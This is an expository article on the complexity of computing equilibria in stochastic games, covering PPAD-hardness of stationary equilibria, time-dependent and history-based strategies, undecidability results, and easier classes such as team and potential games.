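In 2021 Xiaotie Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, even if the permitted error is exponentially small. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford also proved membership in PPAD in 2022, for any number of players. The problem is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game. Rewriting the stochastic game as one payoff table would not be enough to show this, because the table would take exponential space. For example, a player with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary strategies.

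Treating each state separately avoids this. Fix everyone's strategies, and let g(a) be the amount that a player would gain by taking action a once in state s and returning to the usual strategy afterwards, or 0 if the change would lose. A map in the style of John Nash's original proof replaces the probability x(a) by

(x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ g(b)), with the sum running over the player's actions b in that state.

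If a player chooses between two actions with equal probability and the first would gain 0.2, the map raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, about 0.58. Gains and losses average to 0 under the current probabilities, so at least one action in use has no gain. A fixed point leaves that action's probability unchanged, which is possible only if every gain is 0. Then no player can improve by switching actions in any state, so, as in policy iteration, each player's whole strategy is a best response. If one-step gains are at most δ, no player can gain more than δ/(1 − γ) by deviating.

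The link to End-of-Line comes from dividing the strategy space into tiny cells and labelling each corner by a direction in which the map moves it. A cell whose corners carry all the labels contains an approximate fixed point. Any other cell has at most two faces with a certain pattern of labels, and crossing these faces traces a path from cell to cell. The path starts at a known boundary cell and can end only at the boundary or at a cell with all the labels. There may be exponentially many cells, but each has a short name, and solving a system of linear equations gives the players' values at its corners.

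### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Exact equilibria, however, may be impossible to write as lists of fractions. In the zero-sum example with value (√17 − 3)/2, the only optimal probabilities are irrational. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. A problem in FIXP reduces to finding an exact fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact stationary equilibrium is in FIXP because the map above uses only these operations, which are enough to solve the linear equations for the players' values. The class becomes PPAD if multiplication and division are allowed only by constants. Two-player normal-form games fit this restriction and always have a rational equilibrium. A thesis by Hoegh presents a general technique for proving membership in both classes.

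An ε-approximate equilibrium is not necessarily close to an exact one. If one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 0.999, always taking the second is a 0.001-approximate solution, but it is as far as possible from the exact solution. FIXP is the natural class for finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium. For normal-form games with three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding even a rough approximation of this kind is as hard as the square-root-sum problem. The results below concern the easier task of finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

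### When a mediator has nothing to coordinate

In a two-player normal-form game, a CCE is a list of probabilities p(a, b), one for each joint action. The row player must not gain by committing to any other action a′, so

Σ p(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where u₁ is the row player's payoff and the sum runs over all joint actions. The column player has similar constraints. All of them are linear in p, so linear programming finds a CCE. The average of two CCEs is also a CCE.

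In a stochastic game, a stationary CCE has a separate list of probabilities for each state. A player's total payoff depends on products of probabilities from different states, so the constraints are no longer linear. The mediator also becomes useless in a turn-based game. Only one player acts in each state, so the mediator's draw there is just a random choice of that player's action, and draws in different states are independent, so the players could make them themselves. Every stationary CCE of a turn-based game is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues use this fact to show that finding a stationary CCE in these games is just as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

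### A gate made of states and rewards

To prove hardness, Daskalakis and colleagues start from generalised circuits. Each node of such a circuit holds a number between 0 and 1, and each gate requires one node to equal a simple function of others, such as a sum capped at 1. The circuit may have loops, so one cannot always compute the nodes in order. The task is to find numbers that satisfy every gate to within an error ε. Aviad Rubinstein proved that this is PPAD-complete for some constant ε.

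*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) later showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε of at least 1/6.

A stochastic game can store each node's number as the probability that player 1 chooses 1 rather than 0 in that node's state. The following gate, built here for illustration, forces the number x at state v to equal 1 − p, where p is the number at state u. The discount factor is 1/2, and player 2 controls an extra state w.

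| State and choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, choose 0 | 1/4 | 0 | end |
| v, choose 1 | 0 | −1 | w |
| w, stop | 0 | 0 | end |
| w, check | 1 | 1/4 | u or v, equally likely |

State u has the same rewards as v, but choosing 1 in u leads to a different extra state, which belongs to the gate that controls u.

If we ignore for now what happens after the next visit to u or v, checking is worth (1 − p − x)/4 to player 2 and stopping is worth 0. Suppose p = 0.3.

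- If x = 0.6, checking is worth 0.025, so player 2 always checks. Choosing 1 at v is then worth at least 1/2 to player 1 and choosing 0 is worth only 1/4, so player 1 always chooses 1. That contradicts x = 0.6.
- If x = 0.8, checking is worth −0.025, so player 2 always stops. Choosing 1 is then worth nothing to player 1, who always chooses 0. That contradicts x = 0.8.
- If x = 0.7, player 2 is indifferent and can check just often enough to make player 1 indifferent too. If player 1 is also indifferent at u, this probability is 4/9.

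Only x = 0.7 is possible. Later visits do not change the calculation, because each extra state is worth 0 to player 2 in equilibrium. It is worth at least 0, since player 2 can stop. If some extra state were worth more, player 2 would always check at the one worth most. Player 1 would then always choose 1 at v, and checking would no longer yield enough to give the state that value.

Small changes produce other gates. Suppose that player 2 receives 1/6 for checking, and that checking leads to v or either of two inputs, with probability 1/3 each. Then x must equal 1 − p₁ − p₂, or 0 if that is negative. Applying the first gate to the result gives p₁ + p₂, capped at 1. Unequal probabilities multiply an input by a constant. Repeated doubling turns a small difference between two numbers into a 0 or 1, which gives a comparison.

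A gate's output can also be its own input. If u and v are the same state in the first gate, the equation becomes x = 1 − x, and the only solution is 1/2. In a circuit with thousands of gates and many loops, a stationary equilibrium has to satisfy all such equations at once.

An approximate equilibrium satisfies them approximately. Suppose x is δ below 1 − p. If player 2 checks less than three quarters of the time, player 2 could gain at least δ/16 by always checking. Otherwise, player 1 could gain at least δ/8 by always choosing 1 at v. So if neither player can gain more than ε from any starting state, δ is at most 16ε. A similar bound holds when x is too high. The error per gate does not grow with the size of the circuit, so a constant ε is enough for hardness.

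### The theorem and its contrast with zero-sum games

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate perfect Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player turn-based games with γ = 1/2. A perfect equilibrium must hold from every starting state. It follows that finding an ε-approximate perfect stationary CCE is also PPAD-hard in two-player games with γ = 1/2. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so the membership results apply to both problems, which are therefore PPAD-complete.

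In concurrent work, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved a similar but weaker result, for games with as many players as states. Daskalakis and colleagues say that going from many players to two is nontrivial. Two players are enough in the illustration above because player 1 controls all the states that store numbers and player 2 controls all the states that check them.

Turn-based zero-sum games with γ = 1/2 are easier because strategy iteration solves them in strongly polynomial time. The gate does not work in a zero-sum game because it requires player 1 to strongly prefer checking while player 2 is indifferent between stopping and checking. When the players' interests are opposed, player 1 is indifferent whenever player 2 is.

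In the general-sum case, a constant discount factor does not make a stationary equilibrium easier to compute, even though almost nothing beyond the next ten or so steps matters when γ = 1/2. A stationary strategy must use the same action probabilities at every visit to a state. The choice at one state therefore depends on the states a few steps ahead, which depend on states further ahead, and these dependencies can form loops of any length. If strategies may change with time, the dependencies no longer form loops, and an approximate CCE is easy to compute.

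### Which cases the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees hardness for some constant ε but gives no useful indication of its size. When rewards lie between −1 and 1 and totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, the problem is easy if ε is at least 2γ. Each player can take the action with the best immediate reward, because future rewards can change the total by at most 2γ. Hardness at γ = 1/2 extends to any larger constant γ, although the ε for which it holds becomes smaller on this normalised scale. With γ = 0.9, for example, ending the game with probability 4/9 after every step gives an effective discount factor of 1/2.

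The hardness comes from having many states. An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is much easier to find in a one-shot game between two players with N actions each. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that in some such equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly at random from a list of about (log N)/ε² actions, which may include repeats. For constant ε, trying all the lists takes N^(O(log N)) steps, which is quasipolynomial. Two-player turn-based games are therefore harder than two-player one-shot games at constant ε, unless every problem in PPAD has a quasipolynomial algorithm. Special reward structures can make stochastic games easier.

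Anagnostides and colleagues proved in November 2026 that correlated equilibria, in which players may deviate after hearing the mediator's advice, can be PPAD-hard to find even where the mediator is useful. In their games, the strategy sets have dimension d and are too large to list, the permitted error is a fixed inverse power of d, and the equilibrium may use only polynomially many joint strategies. Coarse correlated equilibria of the same games remain tractable. Nobody previously knew how to prove such a hardness result, because the correlated equilibria of these games form a convex set and the known reductions did not produce convex solution sets. The hardness proof for turn-based games avoids this obstacle because stationary equilibria do not form a convex set.

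The theorem also covers only perfect equilibria. Proving that the looser kind is hard to find took a much stronger result about circuits.

### When some gates may fail

Suppose the starting state is drawn uniformly from 10,000 states and a player may gain at most 0.001 on average. The gains over all states can add up to 10, so a player may play badly in several states and leave the corresponding gates completely wrong. But the gain can exceed 0.1 in at most 1% of the states. This looser kind of equilibrium therefore satisfies most gates approximately and may violate the rest.

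In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured that, for some constants ε and δ, it is still PPAD-hard to find numbers that satisfy all but a fraction δ of a circuit's gates to within ε. The corresponding problem for games is to find strategies with which almost every player has almost nothing to gain by changing strategy.

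The name "PCP for PPAD" refers to the PCP theorem, which shows that NP-hard problems can stay hard when an answer need only satisfy most of the constraints. That theorem's proof does not carry over directly to PPAD, because it uses a checker that rejects false claims. A PPAD problem always has a solution, so there is no false claim of solvability to reject.

Daskalakis and colleagues showed that the conjecture implies hardness for the looser kind of stationary CCE, again with two players taking turns and constant ε and γ. Other researchers have used the conjecture in the same way. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (April 2026) argued that market equilibrium problems also need such a theorem, and showed that the conjecture for one set of gates implies the conjecture for another.

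OpenAI proved the conjecture in 2026, in a result the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". The stochastic-game result therefore no longer needs the extra assumption, and finding an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even if players need to do well only on average over the starting state. Some papers still assume the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) does so in a proof about a market for allocating goods, where OpenAI's theorem extends hardness from an error that shrinks as the market grows to a constant error.

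The circuit problem is hard only when the fraction of failed gates is small. For particular versions of the problem, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives explicit fractions above which a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The hardness proof for the looser equilibrium therefore works only when the permitted average gain is small enough.

### Exponential-time assumptions

"Quasilinear" means that the proof turns a problem of size n into one of size n times a power of log n. Any polynomial increase in size would be enough to prove PPAD-hardness, but a smaller increase gives a stronger lower bound on running time. For example, if the original problem takes time 2ⁿ and its translation has size m = n², the proof shows only that solving the translation takes time 2^(√m). With a quasilinear translation, the exponent is m divided by a power of log m, which is much closer to m.

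Babichenko and colleagues used a bound of this kind to argue that the N^(O(log N)) algorithm for one-shot games is close to the best possible. Their reduction, called birthday repetition, divides a circuit with n gates into about √n groups. Each player in the one-shot game chooses a group and the numbers in it, so the game has N actions, where N is roughly 2^(√n). When two players choose groups at random, their groups are likely to have something in common, so the payoffs can depend on whether the numbers agree. If the circuit problem takes time 2ⁿ, solving the game takes about N^(log N). A later proof gave almost the same lower bound without the PCP conjecture, assuming only that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time.

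This assumption is called "ETH for PPAD", after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH states that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment when each of its clauses contains three variables or their negations. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) times a polynomial.

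The two hypotheses are separate, but the refutation affects the strictest version of ETH for PPAD. A formula can express the search for an end of a path with one variable for each wire in the circuits that define the graph. If the circuits have size n, the formula has O(n) variables, so the new algorithm solves End-of-Line in time 2^(o(n)). Generalised circuits with constant ε also translate into formulas with O(n) variables, because a few bits per node give enough precision. An assumption that either problem takes time 2^(cn), where n is the circuit size, is therefore false.

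The lower bound for one-shot games does not need such a strict assumption. If End-of-Line takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), the bound is N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), which is still close to the running time of the known algorithm. Refuting this weaker assumption through 3-SAT would require an algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0, and the new algorithms save far less than that. For n = 2¹⁰⁰, the expression √(log n)/log log n is only about 1.5, ignoring constants. The new algorithm does not refute even the strict assumption if n counts only the bits in each string and the circuits are much larger, because the formula then has too many variables for the algorithm to help. Fortnow and Gasarch explain that the same kind of growth in the number of variables prevents the algorithm from improving the best known methods for the Traveling Salesman problem.

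The hardness results for stationary equilibria do not depend on either hypothesis. They assume only that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, and a faster exponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not contradict that. The refutation also does not make equilibria easier to compute in practice. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

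## What can be computed if strategies use time or history?

The hardness proof for stationary equilibria relies on loops of choices that depend on one another. If strategies may also depend on the number of steps left, these loops disappear, and backward induction works as it does in single-agent planning.

### Backward induction

Suppose a game lasts N steps and its rewards and transition probabilities are known. With one step left, each state is an ordinary one-shot game. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of that game and records each player's payoff. With two steps left, each joint action is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the expected recorded value of the next state, which gives another one-shot game to solve. After N rounds, the algorithm has a strategy for every state and every number of steps left.

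The result is an equilibrium whichever solution the algorithm picks in each one-shot game. The proof is by induction. If no player can gain by deviating in the last k − 1 steps, a player who deviates with k steps left gets at most the recorded values afterwards. The player could therefore gain only by improving their payoff in the current one-shot game, which is impossible because the strategies chosen there are an equilibrium of that game. Jumps between equilibria can keep value iteration from converging, but they don't matter here because the values do not have to converge.

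The running time depends on what has to be computed in each round. Linear programming finds a CCE of each one-shot game, so the whole computation takes time polynomial in N and the size of the joint-action table. Daskalakis and colleagues describe this result as folklore. In a turn-based game, the player who moves picks the action with the highest value, which gives a deterministic Nash equilibrium. In *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels (2010) traces this argument to Harold Kuhn, who used it in 1950 for games written as trees. A tree has a node for every history, whereas a stochastic game needs only one entry for each combination of state and number of steps left.

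With simultaneous moves, finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even if N = 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that stochastic games inherit this hardness from normal-form games. For two players and constant ε and γ, however, the quasipolynomial search over short lists of actions can be used in every round. If a player can gain at most δ by deviating in each round, the total discounted gain is at most δ/(1 − γ).

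### Cutting off the future

For a discounted game that never ends, one can compute an equilibrium of the first H steps and let the players do anything afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, later steps change a player's total by at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ). Deviating cannot raise the total for the first H steps, so this bound is the most a player can gain by deviating. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.0106 at H = 65 and 0.0096 at H = 66, so 66 steps are enough for ε = 0.01.

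| Discount factor γ | Steps needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

The method takes polynomial time if 1/(1 − γ) is at most polynomial in the input size. With γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps.

The gate from the hardness proof shows how easy time-dependent equilibria and hard stationary ones can coexist. In the version where u and v are the same state, player 1 chooses 0 or 1 at v, and after a 1, player 2 either stops or checks at w. A stationary equilibrium must satisfy x = 1 − x, so player 1 chooses 1 half the time. Backward induction gives deterministic choices instead:

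| Steps left | Player 1 at v | Player 2 at w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | check |
| 2 | 1 | check |
| 3 | 1 | stop |
| 4 | 0 | stop |
| 5 | 0 | check |

The pattern repeats every four steps. Player 1 chooses 1 when player 2 is about to check, and player 2 checks when player 1 is about to choose 0. If x(k) is player 1's choice with k steps left, then x(k) = 1 − x(k − 2). This replaces the equation x = 1 − x with a chain of equations that can be solved in order, and the same happens to every loop in a larger circuit.

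Averaging the choices over time does not give a stationary equilibrium. Player 2 checks half the time over the four-step pattern, but with probability 4/9 in the stationary equilibrium.

### Is a clock a reasonable thing to require?

A clock takes little memory, since seven bits can count 66 steps. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, consider it absurd to require a robot to repeat the same action whenever it returns to a location. But Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, point out that strategies with a large memory lead to complex controllers that are harder to build. A designer can also include the number of steps left in the state, which makes the time-dependent strategy stationary but multiplies the number of states by H.

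The players also have to agree on the time and on H. In the gate above, where γ = 1/2, both H = 10 and H = 12 keep the possible gain below 0.01. With H = 10, player 1 starts at v by choosing 1, player 2 checks, and their totals are 9/16 and −7/8. With H = 12, player 1 chooses 0 at once, and their totals are 1/4 and 0. If player 1 uses H = 10 and player 2 uses H = 12, player 1 chooses 1, player 2 stops, and their totals are 0 and −1. Both do worse than in either equilibrium. A larger H does not help, because the pattern continues indefinitely.

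A clock is therefore a mild requirement if one designer programs all the players or the game has a public starting time. The requirement is stronger if players join at different times or choose their horizons separately. Players who use stationary strategies do not need to agree on the time, but they still need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

### Threats in repeated games

Strategies that depend on history can do more than those that depend only on the step number, because players can punish each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they play a known number of times, then by backward induction they defect every time.

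If the game never ends, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so the threat deters defection if γ is at least 1/2. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, the threat always deters defection, because a single gain of 2 does not affect the average.

The folk theorem generalises this example to any repeated game with average payoffs. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. Andersen and Conitzer (2013) state in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* that if some mixture of joint actions gives every player at least their minimax value, then a Nash equilibrium achieves those payoffs. The players follow a fixed sequence of joint actions whose frequencies match the mixture, and if one deviates,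 the others hold that player to the minimax value for ever.

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns this proof into an algorithm for two players. Two linear programs give the minimax values and the punishments, and a third finds a suitable mixture. Such a mixture always exists because each player can guarantee the minimax value by playing safely. The repeated game is therefore easier to solve than a single round, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In a single round, players who randomise must be exactly indifferent between the actions they mix, whereas in the repeated game the threat of punishment can make following the plan strictly better than deviating.

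With three players, two of them must punish the third while randomising independently. Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2010 that finding the harshest such punishment is NP-hard, and that finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is PPAD-hard. If the punishers share random signals that the third player cannot see, linear programming can again find the harshest punishment. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) obtain a polynomial-time algorithm by assuming that players have limited computing power and that public-key encryption is secure, so the punishers can use it to coordinate in secret.

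The harshest punishment is often unnecessary. Andersen and Conitzer let the punishers choose at random from a small sample of their actions. If payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, this limits the punished player's payoff to little more than 1/2, and about a quarter of the outcomes in a two-player game give both players more than 1/2. The method usually fails on zero-sum games, where one player can do better than the minimax value only if the other does worse.

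### Threats when the state changes

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extend the method to two players who play a whole stochastic game over and over. Each round starts in the same state and ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, and the players care about their average payoff per round. There are too many strategies to list in a linear program, so the algorithm works differently:

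1. Solve two zero-sum stochastic games to find what each player can guarantee and how the other can hold them to it.
2. Treat the players as a single agent who maximises w times player 1's payoff plus 1 − w times player 2's. This is an MDP, and each weight w gives a corner of the region of achievable payoffs.
3. Search over w for the point that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. If this point lies between two corners, the players alternate between the corresponding strategies from round to round.
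4. Enforce the result with the punishments from step 1. If the smaller of the two gains is at most ε, have both play safely instead.

Each step of the search at least halves the area in which the best point can lie. With payoffs up to 100 and an error of 0.01, 28 steps are enough.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the threat-based algorithm on grid games with γ = 0.95, in which a player gains 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, the players can race for a shared goal nearby or walk to private goals further away. Under value iteration with correlated equilibria, they raced, for an expected 46.5 each. Under the threat-based algorithm, each got 88.8. One player walks up to the shared goal and waits until the other is about to reach a private goal, and they swap roles in the next round.

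Because every round starts afresh, a deviation cannot do lasting damage. In a single long game, threats have to work in every state the players reach. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) gives an example in which player 0 can stop, leaving both players with 0, or let player 1 choose between the payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Player 0 can hold player 1 to 0 at the start, but cannot enforce (1, 0), because no threat can prevent player 1 from choosing (1, 1) once the choice is offered. Every equilibrium therefore has payoff (1, 1).

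Another of their examples shows what a player has to remember to punish deviations. Player 1 can pass the move to player 2 or to player 0, and player 2 can end the game with a win for player 0 or pass the move to player 0. If player 0 gets to move, player 0 loses and decides which of the others wins. Player 0 can win by threatening to choose player 2 if player 1 passes the move to player 0, and to choose player 1 if player 2 does. A stationary strategy can't make both threats because it responds the same way in both cases. A strategy that depends only on time can, because player 0 gets the move one step earlier from player 1 than from player 2. If both routes took equally long, player 0 would have to remember who had passed the move.

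### Keeping whole sets of values

Threats are harder to use when players randomise at the same time, because nobody can tell from one action whether a player used the agreed probabilities. A more general method stores the set of all equilibrium payoff vectors starting from each state. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed the idea for repeated games. Chris Murray and Geoffrey Gordon, and later Liam MacDermed and Charles Isbell, applied it to correlated equilibria of stochastic games.

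The algorithm starts with a set for each state, large enough to contain every possible payoff vector, and shrinks these sets round by round. It keeps a vector only if the players can obtain it by some joint behaviour now, followed by vectors from the next states' sets. Each player must also do at least as well by following this behaviour as by deviating and then receiving their worst payoff in the next state's set.

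In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 3/4, permanent cooperation is worth 12 to each player and permanent defection is worth 4. Let w be the value of a player's future if they cooperate now. The player is willing to cooperate if 3 + ¾w is at least 5 + ¾ × 4, so w must be at least about 6.7. A promise of 12 is enough, but only because the set of continuation values also contains the threat of 4. Ordinary value iteration stores one vector per state, so it cannot represent both the promise and the threat.

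The sets quickly become complicated. Suppose two players have four joint actions in each state, each action leads to either of two next states, and every set is a polygon with c corners. Averaging two polygons can give 2c corners, and combining the results for four actions can give 8c. A set that starts with four corners could have more than four billion after ten rounds, before the algorithm discards the vectors that players cannot enforce with threats. MacDermed and Isbell limit this growth by approximating each set with a shape whose sides face fixed directions. The number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of players.

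Henzinger and Thejaswini use sets to find Nash equilibria of stopping games, which are certain to end and include discounted games. Their algorithm stores two numbers per player, the payoff from obeying and the best payoff from deviating, and rounds them to a grid of small cubes. With 100 intervals per number, a two-player game needs up to 10⁸ cubes for each state, and a five-player game needs up to 10²⁰.

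### Asking for a particular payoff

Backward induction finds an equilibrium, but it may be bad for every player. A system designer may instead want to know whether any equilibrium keeps each player's payoff within given limits. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every game. This is true even if the question is only whether a given player wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium, and the games are turn-based with ten players who each win or lose.

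The proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can raise, lower and test two whole numbers. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it runs forever. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a game in which player 0 wins with certainty in some equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever. Player 1 picks the instructions, and player 0 keeps the counters, representing the number i by the probability 2⁻ⁱ, so raising a counter by 1 halves the probability.

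The other eight players check the arithmetic. For each counter, one pair watches the odd steps and another pair watches the even steps. One member of each pair can leave the game for a payoff of 1/3, and the other for 1/6. Their chances of winning if they stay add up to 1/2, so both are willing to stay only if the chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6. The chances take these values only when player 0 updates the counter correctly, and player 0 loses if anyone leaves.

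According to *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), the problem is also undecidable without chance moves if the players may randomise and payoffs are not limited to 0 and 1.

The construction needs exact arithmetic over an unlimited number of steps. If we allow equilibria in which a player can gain up to ε by deviating, only a limited number of steps matter in a stopping game, and Henzinger and Thejaswini give an exponential-time algorithm. It returns yes if an exact equilibrium meets the limits, and no if not even an ε-approximate equilibrium meets them to within ε. Otherwise, it may return either answer. The table compares this result with those for stationary strategies, where the known results concern turn-based games.

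| Strategies allowed | Exact equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Any | undecidable | exponential time, PSPACE-hard |
| Stationary | ∃ℝ-complete | NP with an NP oracle, NP-hard |

### Undiscounted games

Without discounting, the future cannot be ignored after any number of steps. Backward induction gives an equilibrium for each fixed number of steps, but that equilibrium may change completely when the number changes, as in the gate above. The usual goal is therefore a uniform equilibrium. This requires that for every ε > 0, a single set of strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium in all sufficiently long games, with nearly the same payoffs in each.

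The fixed-point proof for discounted games fails here because a small change in strategy can make average payoffs jump. If the column player in the Big Match always picks 1, the row player's average payoff is 1 if they predict 1 with any fixed positive probability at each step, but 0 if they never predict 1.

In 2000 Nicolas Vieille proved that every two-player game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Whether this holds for three or more players is still open, and Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls it a foundational problem. The main classes he lists where the answer is yes include turn-based games with any number of players and three-player absorbing games, in which only one state can ever be left. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) adds another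 special case. If a mediator may send the players private signals at every step, an equilibrium exists in every finite game.

The question also matters for discounted games in which players know each other's discount factors only roughly. Neyman shows that if uniform equilibrium payoffs exist, finitely many sets of strategies can cover all the players' possible time preferences. Each set remains an approximate equilibrium when those preferences change slightly, but the strategies may have to depend on history.

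Even games in which players decide only when to stop are not fully understood. Backward induction solves them when there is a deadline. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that three-player games without a deadline also have approximate equilibria. For more than three players, the proof also assumes, roughly, that the players keep receiving new random information that can take a continuous range of values.

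## Which kinds of game are easier?

Finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for stochastic games in general. In the games used to prove this, each player's rewards can be chosen freely, and control of the next state passes from one player to another. Many games restrict the rewards, the transitions or both, and some of these restrictions make an equilibrium much easier to compute.

### Identical rewards

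If all players receive the same reward at every step, we can treat them as one agent who chooses the joint action, which makes the game an MDP. Any method for MDPs then finds an optimal deterministic stationary strategy, and each player carries out their own part of it. This joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gained by deviating would raise the shared total reward above its maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* credits the result to Craig Boutilier (1996) and gives the running time as polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions.

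The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, which is a problem in large teams. Even a one-step team game can be hard if the rewards are given by a short formula rather than a table. For example, if each player sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and the common reward is the number of clauses satisfied, finding the best joint action is NP-hard.

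An equilibrium is a weaker condition, since it only requires that no single player can improve the total. But finding a deterministic one is still complete for PLS, the class of problems where the goal is to find a local optimum and each improvement is easy to find, but there may be exponentially many improvements. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) notes that in the wider class of potential games, described below, this is true even if each player has only two actions.

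Players also have to agree on which optimum to play. Suppose two players each choose one of two doors. If they choose the same door, both get 1 and the game ends. Otherwise they get nothing and try again, with γ = 0.9. Choosing door 1 together and choosing door 2 together are both optimal, but if the players stick to different optima, they get nothing forever. If both toss a fair coin at every attempt, the value v satisfies v = 1/2 + 0.45v, so v is about 0.91. A rule fixed in advance, such as always taking the lowest-numbered door, raises the value to 1.

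### Teams with a partial view

The reduction to an MDP requires every player to see the state. In a decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP, the players share a reward but each receives only a private observation at each step. In the early 2000s, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, even for two players. With three or more players, it remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the state.

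NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Here the question is whether the team can reach a given expected total, and the proof is the plan. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations a player might receive. With two possible observations per step and ten steps, each player has 1,023 such sequences. With two actions to choose from, each player has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic plans, or about 10³⁰⁸.

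A single agent with a partial view also has many possible histories, but it can summarise each one by a probability for every state. As *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* explains, such a summary is not generally available to a team. A player's best action also depends on what the others will do, and therefore on what they have seen.

This hardness result is stronger than PPAD-hardness because it does not depend on any unproved assumption. P and NEXP are known to be different, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Over an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, even for a single agent with a partial view.

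Less interaction between the players makes planning easier. Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that planning for a team is NP-complete if each player has their own part of the state, which the others can neither influence nor observe, and the players' observations together reveal the whole state. Each player then needs to react only to the current state of their own part, so a plan is a short table. If the team also has a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, dynamic programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

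### Markov potential games

Players can have different rewards and still push the game in a common direction. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game by a single function Φ of the starting state and everyone's stationary strategies. Whenever one player changes strategy and the others do not, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ:

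Vᵢ(new) − Vᵢ(old) = Φ(new) − Φ(old).

In a team game, the potential Φ is the common value. Another example of a game with a potential is drivers choosing between roads every day, while the weather changes the speed of each road. The drivers slow one another down, but they don't affect the weather. More generally, the whole game has a potential if the one-step rewards in every state have a potential and the players' actions do not affect the transitions.

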